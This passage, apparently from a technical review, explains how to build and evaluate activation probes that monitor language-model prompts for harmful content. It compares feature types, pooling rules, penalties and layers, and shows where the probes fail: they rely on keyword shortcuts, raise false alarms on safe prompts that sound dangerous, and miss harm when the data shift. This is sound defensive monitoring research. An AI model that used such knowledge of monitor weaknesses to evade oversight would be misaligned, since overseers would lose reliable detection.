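| Data | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery split | harmful and benign | rank and select features |
| Training split | harmful and benign | compute means and standard deviations, fit the weights |
| Validation split | harmful and benign | choose the layer, pooling, C, k and seed |
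| Calibration set | benign prompts like those the probe will monitor | set the threshold |
| Test set | harmful and benign | report AUROC, TPR and FPR once |

Every split leaves fewer prompts for the others. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which an extra split for choosing the final configuration made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for tuning. With fewer than about a thousand labelled prompts, nested cross-validation is therefore better for the first three jobs. The calibration set can stay separate because it needs only benign prompts, which are easy to collect. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, it should contain at least 3,000 prompts, and the test set needs a similar number of benign prompts to verify the result.

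As with cross-validation folds, the builder should keep related prompts in the same split. Paraphrases of one request form a group, as do prompts from one template and turns from one conversation. Contrast pairs also belong together, although splitting them can make the probe look worse instead of better. For example, a probe that learned "kill a Python process" as benign may score "kill a person" too low. Grouping sometimes makes little difference. When Goel and colleagues kept all versions of an arithmetic problem in the same fold, AUROC moved by at most 0.003, but it was already above 0.99.

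The choice of groups determines what the test measures. *SearchInject* used nine categories of planted content for fitting, three for calibration and 13 others for testing, but every technique used to construct the test pages had also appeared during development. Its results therefore apply to new content planted by familiar techniques.

Each reported rate needs a confidence interval. If a probe catches 160 of 200 independent harmful prompts, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from about 74% to 85%. Three false alarms in 3,000 benign prompts give an FPR of 0.1%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. For AUROC, the builder can bootstrap an interval by drawing a new test set of the same size from the old one with replacement, recomputing the AUROC, repeating this 1,000 times and reporting the range of the middle 95% of the results. Tsatsos did this separately within each source of prompts to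 keep the mix the same. If the test set contains related prompts, the builder should draw whole groups of them rather than individual prompts.

These intervals describe one probe with one frozen threshold, which is what an operator needs. A paper that recommends a method should also report how much the TPR and FPR vary when the calibration is repeated with different samples, how many configurations the builder tried, and how often anyone scored the test set. If the builder changes the probe because it did badly on the test set, that set becomes validation data, and the next version needs new test prompts.

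## Controlled comparisons of ways to build a probe

Theory explains what each choice in building a probe does, but finding which choice works best on a given model's activations takes experiments that change one choice at a time and hold the data fixed. Published experiments of this kind disagree on several points, often because their probes pooled tokens differently.

### Sparse or raw inputs

In Anthropic's 2024 experiments on prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the middle layer of two models, an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an L1 penalty for the probes on SAE features and an L2 penalty for those on raw activations. In both cases they picked the penalty strength that scored best on a held-out synthetic dataset. They then tested the probes on several other synthetic datasets and on one they called "human".

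When both kinds of probe took the maximum over all tokens, SAE features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic data, or slightly better. On the "human" data, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum. SAE features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where their AUROC was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. However, 90% of that SAE's training mixture was biology data. Its features therefore drew on a large amount of relevant text that the raw probe never used, an advantage that an off-the-shelf SAE would not have.

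The probe could use academic formatting as a shortcut in both the training and validation data, so tuning the penalty could not have exposed the problem. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature for academic formatting and refitted the probe, it did worse on several synthetic datasets, including the one they had used to choose the penalty, but no worse on the "human" dataset.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Most have little to do with harm, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The main experiments used the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with up to 1,024 training examples per task. The SAE probes used L1-penalised logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose means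 differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared them with five methods trained on the raw activations, including L2-penalised logistic regression, boosted trees and small neural networks. For each method, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the best validation AUROC.

They then simulated a builder who picks one method per task by validation AUROC, first from the raw-activation methods alone and then with SAE probes added. The builder picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. Selection noise would produce a small fall like this if the SAE probes were no better than the other methods. SAE probes also brought no average gain when there were very few training examples or the classes were unbalanced, and they did not outperform logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

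The comparison used layer 20, which favours the raw-activation methods because it was their best layer. It also shortlisted SAEs by their average test scores, which favours the SAE probes. Neither bias seems large enough to hide a consistent advantage across the 113 tasks.

The same paper offers an explanation for the more favourable result at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues had taken the maximum of each input over all tokens, for SAE features and raw coordinates alike. That suits an SAE feature, which stands for something that either occurs in a text or does not. A raw coordinate mixes many things, and its maximum has no clear meaning, so it makes a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with different pooling, using 60 of their datasets for the pooled probes:

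| SAE probe reads | Raw-activation probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| maximum over tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| either, chosen on validation data | last token or attention-weighted average, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent benefit of SAE features in the second row disappeared once the raw probe could also read the whole text.

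Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more positive conclusion about SAE features, using data much closer to harm detection. They probed a version of GPT-4o on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI's moderation categories, and concentrated on harassment and violence. From an SAE with about 512,000 features, they kept the 1,000 whose means differed most between classes. Probes that used each feature's maximum over tokens generally beat a probe on the raw activations at the last token.

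Their further tests suggest that pooling accounted for much of the SAE probe's advantage. SAE features did substantially worse when read only at the last token than with the maximum over tokens. For raw activations, neither the maximum nor a mean of rescaled activations improved on the last token. They did not try an attention-weighted average, the baseline that cut the win rate from 19.6% to 8.7% in the other study. A raw probe with better pooling might therefore have matched their SAE probe.

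The test data also limit how precisely their results can distinguish between methods. Tillman and Mossing kept a fixed 20% of passages for testing and don't describe a validation split, although they swept the penalty, the layer and the number of features. If they used the test passages to make those choices, the AUROCs are somewhat too high. The harassment test set has 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018.

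The evidence on translated text is mixed. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, SAE probes held up worse than last-token raw probes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced one such failure to a single feature, which detected "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored 0.64 after translation into French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes held up better than raw probes on their translated prompts, but their SAE was trained mostly on biology. These studies do not suggest that SAE features are robust to translation in general.

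The case for SAE features is stronger when they are used to inspect the training data. For harassment, a probe needed only ten features to be competitive when training data were plentiful, and a person can read ten descriptions. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation, and found that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. Running the raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text showed that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found this without an SAE, although that takes more work than looking up a feature's description.

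### How strong a penalty

There is little direct evidence on C. Cunningham and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing both swept the penalty strength for probes on harmful content, but they report only the values they selected, without scores for the others. Mei and Ma chose their penalty using validation data. The table converts the selected values to scikit-learn's C. For Cunningham and colleagues, this assumes that their reported strengths of 100 and 10,000 correspond to 1/C.

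| Study | Inputs | Penalty | Winning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | raw, last token | L2 | 0.01 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | raw, mean over tokens | L2 | 0.0001 |
| Tillman and Mossing | raw | L2 | 0.001 |
| Tillman and Mossing | SAE features | L1 | 0.1 |
| Mei and Ma | SAE features, Gemma 3 4B | elastic net | 0.08 |
| Mei and Ma | SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | elastic net | 0.8 |

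These values can't be compared closely, because the effect of C depends on the scale of the inputs and the number of examples. Still, all six are below scikit-learn's default of 1, and those for raw activations are 0.01 or less. The default penalty is therefore probably too weak for raw activations. Without the scores for the values of C that weren't chosen, we can't tell how much the default lowers AUROC. The type of penalty may matter less than its strength, since Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in performance between L1 and L2.

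Cunningham and colleagues needed the strongest penalty for a probe that they fitted to averaged activations but applied to single tokens. Averaging over a long prompt cancels much of the variation between tokens, so a direction that hardly varies among the averages can vary a great deal from token to token. A large weight on that direction would make the token scores erratic. Because the averaged data show little of this variation, the penalty has to keep such weights small.

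Mei and Ma took their 1,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard moderation tool, and kept near-duplicates in the same split. They divided each SAE feature by its root-mean-square value on the training prompts, without subtracting the mean, so that inactive features stayed at zero. Their penalty was an elastic net, mostly L1 (r = 0.9). Among penalty strengths whose validation AUROC was within 0.002 of the best, they chose the one that kept the fewest features. They used no test data to set the penalty or the threshold.

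The resulting probes kept 415 of 65,536 features for Gemma and 862 of 32,768 for Llama. On the 300 test prompts, their AUROCs were 0.941 (95% interval about 0.91 to 0.96) and 0.919 (about 0.88 to 0.95). The threshold allowed at most 5% false positives among the benign validation prompts. On the test prompts, the false positive rates were 7.3% and 6.0%, and the true positive rates were 77% and 67%. With about 150 benign prompts in each split, that is 11 and 9 false positives where 7 or 8 would be expected, a difference well within sampling error.

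A small part of the excess could also come from using the same validation prompts to choose the layer, the penalty and the threshold. Mei and Ma did not fit a pure L1 or L2 probe for comparison, so their results show that an elastic net works on this task, but not that it works better than either penalty alone.

### Which layer, and which part of it

The best layer differs from study to study. Tillman and Mossing got the best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, 39% of the way through. They ran that search with an early version of their probe, so another layer might suit their final probes better. In early experiments on Claude models, Cunningham and colleagues found that probe quality stayed high up to the final layer.

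Mei and Ma compared three of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Layer 24 had a validation AUROC of 0.935, against 0.918 for layer 8 and 0.919 for layer 16. With 150 prompts per class, each figure has a standard error of about 0.016, roughly the size of the gap, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because all three layers used the same prompts. This fits with Tsatsos's results on XSTest, where the chosen layer moved between 12 and 23. A builder should search over layers for each new model, but needn't worry much about choosing between two that score almost the same.

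Probe builders can also choose where to read within each layer. A transformer layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, and a probe can read either output before it is added.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, compared attention outputs with the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, using ten harmful prompts per kind and ten ordinary Alpaca instructions. They then tested the probes together, taking the highest of the 55 scores, on 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models.

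| Where the probe reads | Mean test accuracy | Mean accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The first column is weak evidence of which is better, because each probe had only 20 prompts, split 80/10/10, which leaves two for testing. The task was also easy, since Shah and colleagues could remove a probe's direction from the activations and still train a highly accurate new probe on what was left.

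In the second column, guessing would score 0.50, so both combinations did badly. The residual-stream version generally classified the maths problems as safe but missed many of the HarmBench requests. Without an AUROC, we can't tell whether this version ranked the two groups poorly or just had its threshold in the wrong place.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares probes on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The probes read all layers at once and are scored by log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false-positive rates. On conversations about chemical weapons, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 12.0 points on Llama 3.1, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma 2. The gaps were smaller on biological weapons, where attention outputs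 led by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.4 on Gemma, and MLP outputs led by 3.6 on Qwen.

It's not obvious why the residual stream should do worse, because it contains the same outputs in summed form. If r is the residual stream after layer l, and a and m are that layer's attention and MLP outputs, then

r(l) − r(l−1) = a(l) + m(l)

A linear probe that reads the residual stream at every layer can compute this difference itself by giving neighbouring layers opposite weights. This gives it the sum of a and m, though not each one separately. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the probe was fitted. The residual streams of neighbouring layers are nearly identical, so gradient descent has to find a small difference between large, highly correlated inputs, and He and colleagues trained for only 10 to 20 passes over the data. Rescaling the inputs or training for longer might narrow the gap. Either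 way, attention and MLP outputs are worth including in the search on validation data.

### How to combine the tokens

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained every probe on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets, among them medical transcripts, tool-use logs and attempts to provoke harmful answers in several languages. The six rules were:

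- the mean over tokens
- the last token
- the highest token score
- the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens
- a "softmax" average that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores
- an attention-weighted average, with a second set of learned weights that determines how much each token counts

The attention-weighted average had the highest mean AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, so the researchers used it for their main results. On the test data, the softmax average scored slightly higher than the attention-weighted average, and the mean scored just below both. All three rules take every token into account. Using only the last token gave consistently poor results, and the two rules based on a maximum came close to these three on only one dataset, a set of medical dialogues.

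McKenzie and colleagues got a poor result from the last token, whereas Tillman and Mossing found it better than a mean. Tillman and Mossing drew their training and test passages from the same collection. McKenzie and colleagues trained on short synthetic texts and tested on transcripts and logs that end quite differently, which could easily change what the last token's activations contain. Tillman and Mossing also rescaled each token's activation vector to the same length before averaging. Neither study tested whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

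Cunningham and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of pooling rules, because two of their probes were fitted in the same way and differed only in how they scored a prompt. Both learned their weights from activations averaged over the whole prompt. At test time, the first probe scored the average. The second scored every token separately, giving a value s between 0 and 1, and kept a running average

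E(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 E(t−1)

starting from zero. The prompt's final score is the highest value that E reaches. One token with s = 1 among zeros brings E to only 0.5, while three in a row bring it to 0.875. The rule therefore responds to a short harmful passage anywhere in a long prompt, but discounts a single stray token.

The test prompts included about 4,000 harmful biology questions, disguised in various ways, and 2,500 attacks that people had used successfully against Anthropic's defences. By log-space AUROC, the probe that scored the mean did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier in the study, which uses 0.6% as much compute as the model it protects. The running-average probe did better than a classifier that uses 2% and worse than one that uses 9%. Changing how the probe pooled its scores therefore improved its performance by more than the difference between the 0.6% and 2%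 classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues got a similar result with a third probe. They appended a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and read the activations at the end of the question. The model itself then gathers the relevant information at one token. Tillman and Mossing tested the same idea under the name "prompted probing" and found that it beat an ordinary last-token probe, most clearly when training examples were few. It also generalised to new languages and formats at least as well as the ordinary probe. The added text requires extra computation, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 3% of the main model's in their setting, compared with 0.1% for the running average. Adding SAE features to prompted probing did not substantially improve it further.

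The mean was among the best rules for McKenzie and colleagues and the worst for Cunningham and colleagues, and text length probably explains much of the difference. According to He and colleagues, the high-stakes conversations average about 300 tokens, and their own conversations about chemical and biological weapons average about 3,000. A harmful passage of 30 tokens would make up 10% of an average high-stakes conversation but only 1% of an average weapons conversation.

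He et al. tried to reduce the false alarms that a few alarming words can trigger in long technical conversations. Their probe scores every token while the model is writing its reply and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Earlier probes of this kind let the highest-scoring windows dominate. He et al. instead average the eight highest windows during training, so that a verdict of "harmful" needs support from several windows. For benign conversations, they also penalise variance between windows to discourage isolated spikes. The following results are log-space AUROCs, in percent, on the chemical-weapons data.

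| Pooling during training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within windows, then the maximum | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Windows weighted by their scores | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the top eight windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Mean of the top eight, with variance penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

The step from the first row to the second is far larger than the later ones. Moving to the top eight windows adds one to two points, but repeated runs of that method had standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.8 points. The variance penalty adds less than one further point. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well removed the gain, probably because harmful content often appears in several separate places.

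The requirement for several windows is also fairly weak because the windows overlap. The window moves one token at a time, so each token falls within 16 consecutive windows. A token that scores 32 points above its surroundings raises all 16 averages by 2 points, and the top eight windows may all rank highest because of that one token. Choosing windows that don't overlap would enforce the requirement more strictly.

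The improvement was larger on biological weapons, where He and colleagues report that their method removed 31% of the remaining error from a baseline with an AUROC of 0.974, which brings it to about 0.982, and raised the TPR at 1% FPR by a relative 36% or so. On the shorter high-stakes conversations, the method trailed the best other probe by up to 1.4 points of log-space AUROC. The choice of pooling rule seems to matter most on long inputs, and a builder should make that choice using validation prompts of the same length as those the probe will monitor.

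### How many examples

People building a probe often have plenty of benign text but very few confirmed examples of what they want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negative examples help. Their tasks were detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonesty with Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. Neither spam nor dishonesty is harmful content in the sense used so far, but the shortage of positive examples is the same.

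Each probe was trained on between 1 and 150 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives improved performance on balanced test sets, averaged over the five best types of probe.

| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
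| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

Extra negatives help only up to a point, because the sampling variance of the difference between two class means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This sum is 2 with one example of each class, 1.0006 with one positive and 1,750 negatives, and 1 with two of each. For a mean-difference probe, an unlimited supply of negatives therefore reduces the variance as much as doubling a small balanced set. A probe that also uses correlations between coordinates can gain more, because the negatives help identify which directions vary for harmless reasons. With 50 or more positives, the variance is already small, so halving it matters less.

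Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments because, they argued, a builder with three positive examples can't spare any for validation. They instead fixed C at 1 for the logistic regressions. Their fits weighted the two classes equally while keeping the total weight equal to the number of examples, so one positive with 1,750 negatives has a total weight of 1,751, against 2 for one positive with one negative. With C fixed, the penalty in the larger set is about 875 times weaker relative to the average loss. Adding negatives therefore also weakened the effective regularisation, which complicates the comparison. A different C might have made the gain larger or smaller.

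The lack of a validation set also affects which results they summarise. They chose the five best types of probe from a larger group by AUROC, presumably on the test data. That inflates the absolute scores, although it should affect the difference between the two training sets less. The spam task was also easier than a real one, because they kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly when asked.

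Training on more negative emails did not clearly improve detection of spam text messages. With 1 to 10 positive emails for training, AUROC on text messages rose by 0.012, but the TPR at 1% FPR fell by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. Training on thousands of ordinary emails helps a probe recognise ordinary emails, which is of limited use for text messages.

Another option is to generate artificial positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR at 1% FPR by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes seemed to learn the generator's style.

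A few real examples from the setting where a probe will run can improve it more than a large synthetic set. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic conversations and continued training it on small samples from the development data, half of them high-stakes. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that the synthetic set had about 8,000 examples and that adding 32 real ones raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 real examples, it exceeded 0.97, higher than any language-model monitor they had tried. The monitors received no such examples, so this shows the value of relevant data more than an advantage of probes. The synthetic data remained useful throughout, since even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both kinds did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

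The best pooling rule also depends on the amount of training data. In the same study, the plain mean did best with small training sets, and the attention and softmax averages overtook it only with more examples. This is expected for the attention-weighted average, which has twice as many weights to learn. A builder with a few dozen labelled prompts is therefore better off with a simple pooling rule and a strong penalty, and can reconsider both as more labelled traffic comes in.

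## Tests of what a probe reads beyond the words of a prompt

A probe can turn out to be a keyword detector even if its builder keeps every split separate, tunes the regularisation penalty properly and scores the test set only once. Harmful and benign prompts usually come from different collections, which differ in vocabulary, format and length as well as in harmfulness. A random split carries these differences into both the training set and the test set, so a probe that has learned only these differences will score well on both.

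Surface differences between harmful and benign prompts need not be large to produce a high AUROC. If five independent cues, such as a question mark or a certain opening verb, each occur in 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones, counting how many of them a prompt contains gives an AUROC of 0.98.

### Text-only baselines

The cheapest check is to fit a second classifier to the same labels without the activations. It is usually a logistic regression on word counts weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more weight. In the version that Tsatsos used, a word that occurs c times in a prompt, and in N_w of the N training prompts, gets the value

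(1 + ln c) · (1 + ln((1 + N)/(1 + N_w)))

With 450 prompts, the second factor is 1.8 for a word found in 200 of them and 6.4 for a word found in only one. Each prompt's values are then scaled to unit length. Other versions count pairs of neighbouring words or short runs of characters.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline. The baselines include simple features such as the length of a question and its number of capitalised words. The comparison uses the probe's peak score, which slightly favours the probe because the best of many scores is partly luck.

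Classifiers that use only a prompt's text do very well on common harm datasets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained two TF-IDF classifiers on just 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and they separated other AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe prompts with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. A score of 0.99 on such data is therefore very little evidence that a probe reads anything beyond the words.

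Even a probe that beats the baseline may not recognise what the user wants to do. The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about the request that the text lacks. The baseline uses the same text more crudely and needs more labels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that the baseline's AUROC on toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Training a word classifier on examples of "kill" doesn't help it classify "murder", whereas a language model already represents the two words similarly. With a few hundred labels, a probe may therefore score higher because it recognises synonyms, which is still useful in a monitor.

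The penalty can also bias a comparison between a probe and a text classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find errors made by a safety classifier. Depending on the safety classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items it had missed, while a classifier using text features caught 7% to 56%. The smallest gap was 21.6 points. However, the text classifier's C was set to 1 without tuning. TF-IDF values are small, so they need large weights, which the penalty at C = 1 discourages. Tuning might narrow the gap, though it probably wouldn't close it.

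### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads something the model represents or learns the task on its own. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

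| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, limited to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two full-size probes are equally accurate, but the neural network can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The right amount of weight decay (an L2 penalty) also raised selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not do so reliably. The layer that looks best can also depend on whether layers are compared by accuracy or selectivity. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

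*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task that assigns each word a random tag looks nothing like language, and that the ideal model for it would only memorise the tags. The objection matters less if the task is used only to measure memorisation.

A random-label control for harm probes needs labels that follow some structure that recurs in the test set. If every prompt gets its own random label, no classifier can predict the labels of new prompts, and the control AUROC is 0.5 for every probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies structured controls to probes on the successive steps of a model's reasoning, where earlier steps have a higher success rate. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.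 Each control probe uses the penalty chosen for the real one. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they were detecting more than position.

The equivalent control for harm would be to shuffle labels within each source of prompts. If all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the benign ones from Alpaca, shuffling changes nothing, because every prompt in a source has the same label. No control can then separate harmfulness from source, so the builder needs different data.

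A highly selective probe can still be a keyword detector. Alarming words predict the label in most harm datasets, so a probe that relies only on those words does well on the real task and badly on the random labels of a control task. Control tasks therefore detect memorisation by the probe but not shortcuts in the data.

### New datasets and rewritten prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made the best-known case that harm probes rely on shortcuts. They fitted support-vector machines to the last token's final-layer activations in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, the support-vector machines were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words or short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

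Probes were then trained on Alpaca plus one of two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested on datasets they had not seen. Their accuracy was 79% to 95% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, but 0% to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench.

Each of these test sets contains only one class, so accuracy on AdvBench is the true-positive rate at the default threshold. With a rate of 0.4%, a monitor using that threshold would miss almost all the harmful prompts in AdvBench, but without an AUROC, the result doesn't show whether the probe also ranks prompts badly.

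The form of the prompts probably explains much of the failure on AdvBench. AdvBench and most of Alpaca consist of commands, while the harmful training sets consist mainly of questions. A probe that learned "questions are harmful" would score almost perfectly in training and miss AdvBench almost entirely. The results by layer fit this explanation, because first-layer activations already gave 94% to 98% accuracy on the original data, even though the last token's activation at that layer can reflect little of the meaning of the rest of the prompt.

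In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to change the phrasing. These are the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca:

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless versions flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
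|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The false alarms on harmless versions show that these probes respond to phrasing. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Language models wrote both the paraphrases and Alpaca, so the paraphrases may resemble the benign training data. Scores for harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way would show whether the probe still recognises harm or passes anything paraphrased. Some of the replacements were also strange, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", because the instructions asked for words that sound similar.

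The same probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. Changing the classifier made little difference. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only 23% to 30% of the harmless versions correctly. The probes failed to a similar degree on base models and chat models.

*The Illusion of Intent* tested vocabulary more directly by deleting the most predictive words, and its probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score 0.5, but these probes ranked nearly every pair of prompts the wrong way round, so reversing their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The deletion must have left or created some other difference between the classes.

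This suggests that probe builders should hold out whole datasets, not just individual prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this for linear probes across 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar attacks, leaving out one dataset at a time.

### Prompts with alarming words in both classes

XSTest is a harder test because its safe and unsafe prompts share their alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models before any chat training) and tested them in eight rounds, each on a group of prompt types left out of training. The best text-only classifier, which counts runs of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using only prompt length reached 0.508. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, and each beat the best text classifier in all eight rounds.

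The text classifier was at some disadvantage. Its regularisation penalty was not tuned (C = 1), and it was tested on prompts about subjects such as killing processes after training on other topics with different words. Still, the probes' average lead of 0.15 to 0.20 is too large to be explained by the penalty, so on XSTest they detect something that word counts miss.

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested it on OR-Bench, comparing the toxic prompts with those that only sound harmful. The last column uses a stricter threshold, which catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

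| Base model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Alarming but benign flagged | Toxic flagged, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 34% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

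The probes' lead over text shrinks to 0.03 for Llama, where the confidence intervals overlap, and stays at 0.20 for the largest model. The probes flag at most 3% of the ordinary requests in Alpaca, and they separate toxic prompts from these with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. All four would have looked excellent if Alpaca had been the only benign test set, but they flag 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound dangerous. Some of these false alarms may be label errors, because OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation.

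The last column is the most alarming, but the new dataset probably explains only part of it.

By the Gaussian formula, a probe with these XSTest AUROCs would need a threshold slightly below zero to catch 90% of unseen unsafe prompts. Such a threshold would flag more toxic prompts than the default of zero, but the threshold actually used flags far fewer, so it probably comes from scores on the probes' own training prompts, which overfitting pushes far from zero. Tsatsos instead attributes the drop in flagged prompts to the lower scores of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Under either explanation, an operator who copies a threshold from one dataset to another would miss most of the harmful prompts.

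### Reusing a probe on a later model

That study mainly tested whether a probe still works after its model has been trained further. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat model built from that base and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from it by training it on text written by a stronger model. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

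The transferred probes still worked, although the direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes form round Gaussian clouds and the direction rotates by an angle θ, a fixed probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d′. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on that model has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 35.1 degrees would reduce d′ to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The transferred probe's measured AUROC was 0.897. AUROC is not very sensitive to d′ near the top of its scale, so even a large rotation has a limited effect.

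Tsatsos also measured the rotation of 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and testing the probe on labelled prompts is better.

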